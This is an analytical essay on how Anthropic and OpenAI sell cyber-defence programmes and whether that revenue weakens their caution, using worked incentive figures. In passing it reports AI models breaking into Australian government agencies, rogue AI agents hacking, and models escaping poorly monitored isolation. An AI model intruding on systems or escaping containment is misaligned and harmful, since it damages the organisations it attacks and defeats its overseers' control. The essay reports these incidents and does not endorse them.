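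Outside testing can also check a lab's claims that its model is dangerous. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could match elite human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. That claim is both a warning to the public and an advertisement to anyone who defends computers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic targets vulnerability detection gains with Claude Security public beta*, the UK institute confirmed that the model was more capable at this work. It was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

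### How labs sell defence

Anthropic and OpenAI now sell defences against the kind of attack their models can help carry out. Three programmes make up much of this business.

Claude Security, which Anthropic opened to its large business customers in April, searches their code for flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) explains that the tool traces how data moves between parts of a program instead of looking only for known patterns. It then rechecks each suspected flaw, rates its own confidence and drafts a repair. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that the next generation of models, some of which it was building, would be especially good at exploiting flaws without human help, and told organisations to act now.

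Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model. OODA Loop's *The AI cybersecurity boom may be creating a bigger problem* reported that roughly 40 organisations had access and that Anthropic had kept the model from wider release because of the danger. *AI Labs Could Earn $50 Billion From Cyber Defense in 2027* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the launch partners included JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader programme for approved security teams. Anthropic says the work has uncovered more than 129,000 verified flaws.

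OpenAI's Daybreak programme works largely through security companies and consultancies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes two levels of access for these partners. Daybreak Blue covers general defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more closely supervised work such as simulated attacks on a client's systems. The partners' customers get the results but can't use the models directly. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that some partners can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse risky tasks.

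OpenAI's partner page, *Daybreak Defense Network*, describes how 16 companies use its models. One of them, Abnormal, uses the models to detect and contain "rogue AI" in its customers' cloud systems. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and TrendAI use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a firm that switches security companies may still depend on the same two labs.

Some of the help is free, but recipients may have to do much of the work. Anthropic offers participating open-source projects a vulnerability scanner, but no person checks or sorts its reports, according to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026). Anthropic warns that some reports may be wrong, so the projects' maintainers, often volunteers, have to work out which ones matter.

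If a project receives 60 reports, 20 of them wrong, and each takes an hour to assess, a volunteer with five spare hours a week would need 12 weeks to assess them all, before repairing anything. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar model might find some of the 40 real flaws. The project is still better off knowing about the flaws, but the lab has contributed only the reports, and volunteers must do the harder work of checking them and making repairs.

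OpenAI set up its Patch the Planet initiative with the security firm Trail of Bits to help turn findings into repairs. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that more than 30 open-source projects, including cURL and Python, had agreed to take part.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic named cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity in its filing of October 26, according to EconoTimes. The same article cites a report in The Economist that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, forecast that the company would have a "huge business" in cybersecurity within two years. In November, *OpenAI总裁：网络安全业务的规模可能超过编程业务* (2026), a brief from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, reported that Friar and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected cybersecurity to be a bigger opportunity than coding.

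Friar's public warnings about cybersecurity may be sound, but they also support OpenAI's effort to sell security products. In September she told a podcast that business leaders who don't discuss cybersecurity with their teams each morning are failing their companies, according to 赵 in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*.

*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the largest figure, forecasting that the labs will earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027. By comparison, Faisal puts Anthropic's entire revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. The forecast rests partly on the labs' investor relations teams, who told SemiAnalysis that they had several deals worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It would take 500 deals of $100 million each to reach $50 billion, so several such deals are weak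 support for the total.

Demand could also fade. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber et al., 2026) quotes satisfied customers, including one who partly replaced costly consultants with AI models. But another founder said that many of the flaws he had seen came from older systems. Once firms have fixed those flaws, they may need less help, unless newer models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

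### Does selling defence weaken a lab's caution?

Nanos and colleagues accuse the labs of "creating the disease, and selling the vaccine". The accusation contains an argument about incentives:

1. A lab's models make attacks easier.
2. The lab profits from selling defences against attacks.
3. The lab therefore has less reason to reduce the danger.

The evidence for the first premise is good, since both a government tester and Anthropic itself say that the models can help attackers. Some incidents involved no human attacker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security*, notes that OpenAI's own models had broken into four Australian government agencies. But not every recent disaster supports the premise. Nanos and colleagues open with a list that includes a theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but EconoTimes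 points out that nothing Binance disclosed connects the theft to AI.

A common reply is that rivals would create the same danger anyway by building similar models and, in some cases, publishing the weights. ITWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected Chinese researchers to match Mythos within six to 12 months. If rivals would have caught up anyway, the first lab to release such a model is responsible only for bringing the danger forward, but the harm can still be large. Suppose attacks with the model cost the world $1 billion a month, and a rival would have released a similar one nine months later. The first lab's release would then account for about $9 billion of losses, and more if it also helped rivals catch up sooner.

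The reply can also serve as a sales pitch. In October, Friar urged companies to prefer Western models for cybersecurity. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes a Chinese expert who saw competitive pressure behind her remarks and said there was too little evidence that Western models were safer. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper and has its own interest in the dispute, but OpenAI's incidents in Australia make the expert's point harder to dismiss.

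The second premise is probably true, although revenue isn't the same as profit. Faisal reports that in September OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and Anthropic's open-source scanner earns nothing directly. A subsidy can still lead to later sales, as Microsoft's free security upgrades did.

The conclusion depends on how much one lab's caution would reduce its own defence sales. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $20 million a year and saves it $50 million by preventing incidents that would drive customers away. A lab with no defence business gains $30 million a year by adopting it. Now suppose the lab also makes a $400 million annual profit from defence, which falls in proportion to the number of attacks worldwide.

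| Share of all attacks the safeguard prevents | Defence profit lost | Lab's net gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $30 million |
| 2% | $8 million | $22 million |
| 5% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $40 million | −$10 million |

The lab loses money on the safeguard only if the safeguard prevents more than 7.5% of all attacks. If rivals' models create most of the danger, one lab's safeguard won't prevent that many, so its defence business gives it little reason to be careless. The conflict of interest is strongest for a lab whose model is far ahead of the others, because that lab's decisions have the largest effect on the number of attacks.

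Anthropic was in roughly that position with Mythos in April and chose to restrict the model, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. But restricting a model can also be profitable, because it makes access more valuable. Anthropic blocks risky security requests on Claude Opus 4.7 and lets organisations apply for an exemption, while OpenAI gives approved partners a model that refuses less often. Both companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep some limits on what the general public can do with their models.

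A rule covering the whole industry would create a greater conflict of interest. If it halved the number of attacks, the lab in the example would lose $200 million in defence profit, far more than it saved on incidents. If the argument is right, labs with large defence businesses will resist strict common rules even while they adopt safeguards of their own. So far, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for regulation, which is public evidence against this prediction. A better test would be whether they support specific rules that would cut their labs' defence sales.

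### Early access for defenders

OpenAI justifies these programmes mainly by arguing that they give defenders a head start. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack tools become widely available. There is some evidence that early access works. EconoTimes reports that a researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security firm Wiz found the same flaw separately, so somebody would probably have reported it anyway.

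More than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asks for a worldwide surge in defence. Many signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and CrowdStrike, would profit from such a surge. But Citi, General Motors and Visa also signed, and they are more likely to buy the extra defence than sell it, so their support suggests that the danger is real.

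A head start protects only defenders who can repair flaws before it ends. If defenders get a model 90 days before attackers have something similar, a bank that repairs a flaw in 30 days is safe, while a volunteer project that takes 120 days is exposed for a month. OpenAI says of its own service that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization." Similarly, Anthropic's count of 129,000 verified flaws doesn't show how many have been repaired.

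Early access also leaves the conflict of interest in place, though it may make the labs' tools well worth buying. Similarly, a vaccine can save lives even if its maker helped to spread the disease, and the maker may still have had too little reason to stop it.

### What incidents cost a lab

Incidents can harm a lab's reputation and make it lose customers and, as explained in the previous section, pay damages. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic warned investors about security failures and liabilities that its insurance might not cover. These risks give a lab much more reason to prevent attacks that people can trace to its models than attacks that nobody can trace, and attackers try not to leave traces.

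Known incidents have not stopped the industry's growth. Anthropic filed for its share sale after what Associated Press' *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026) described as a string of hacking incidents by rogue AI agents. Its shares closed on November 30 about 28% above their initial price, according to Faisal. OpenAI has told investors that it expects its revenue to triple in 2027. Both companies might have done even better without the incidents. But Dotan and colleagues thought the alarm over AI was plainly good for sales of cyber defence, so an incident may bring in some revenue as well as drive some away.

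Labs have also neglected cheap precautions. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* said the labs had not isolated their models well enough and that nobody seemed to be watching them. The speaker thought a team of human monitors would have been enough to stop the escapes. These lapses show that the fear of losing customers didn't make the labs careful enough, but they don't show that revenue from selling defences was the cause. Haste and overconfidence would also explain them, and can affect a lab that sells no defences.

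Investors and regulators would need to see defence revenue separately from other income to check whether a lab becomes slower to add safeguards as that revenue grows. A lab could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping the people who sell its defences out of decisions about when to release a model, and by not giving anyone who makes those decisions a bonus from defence sales.
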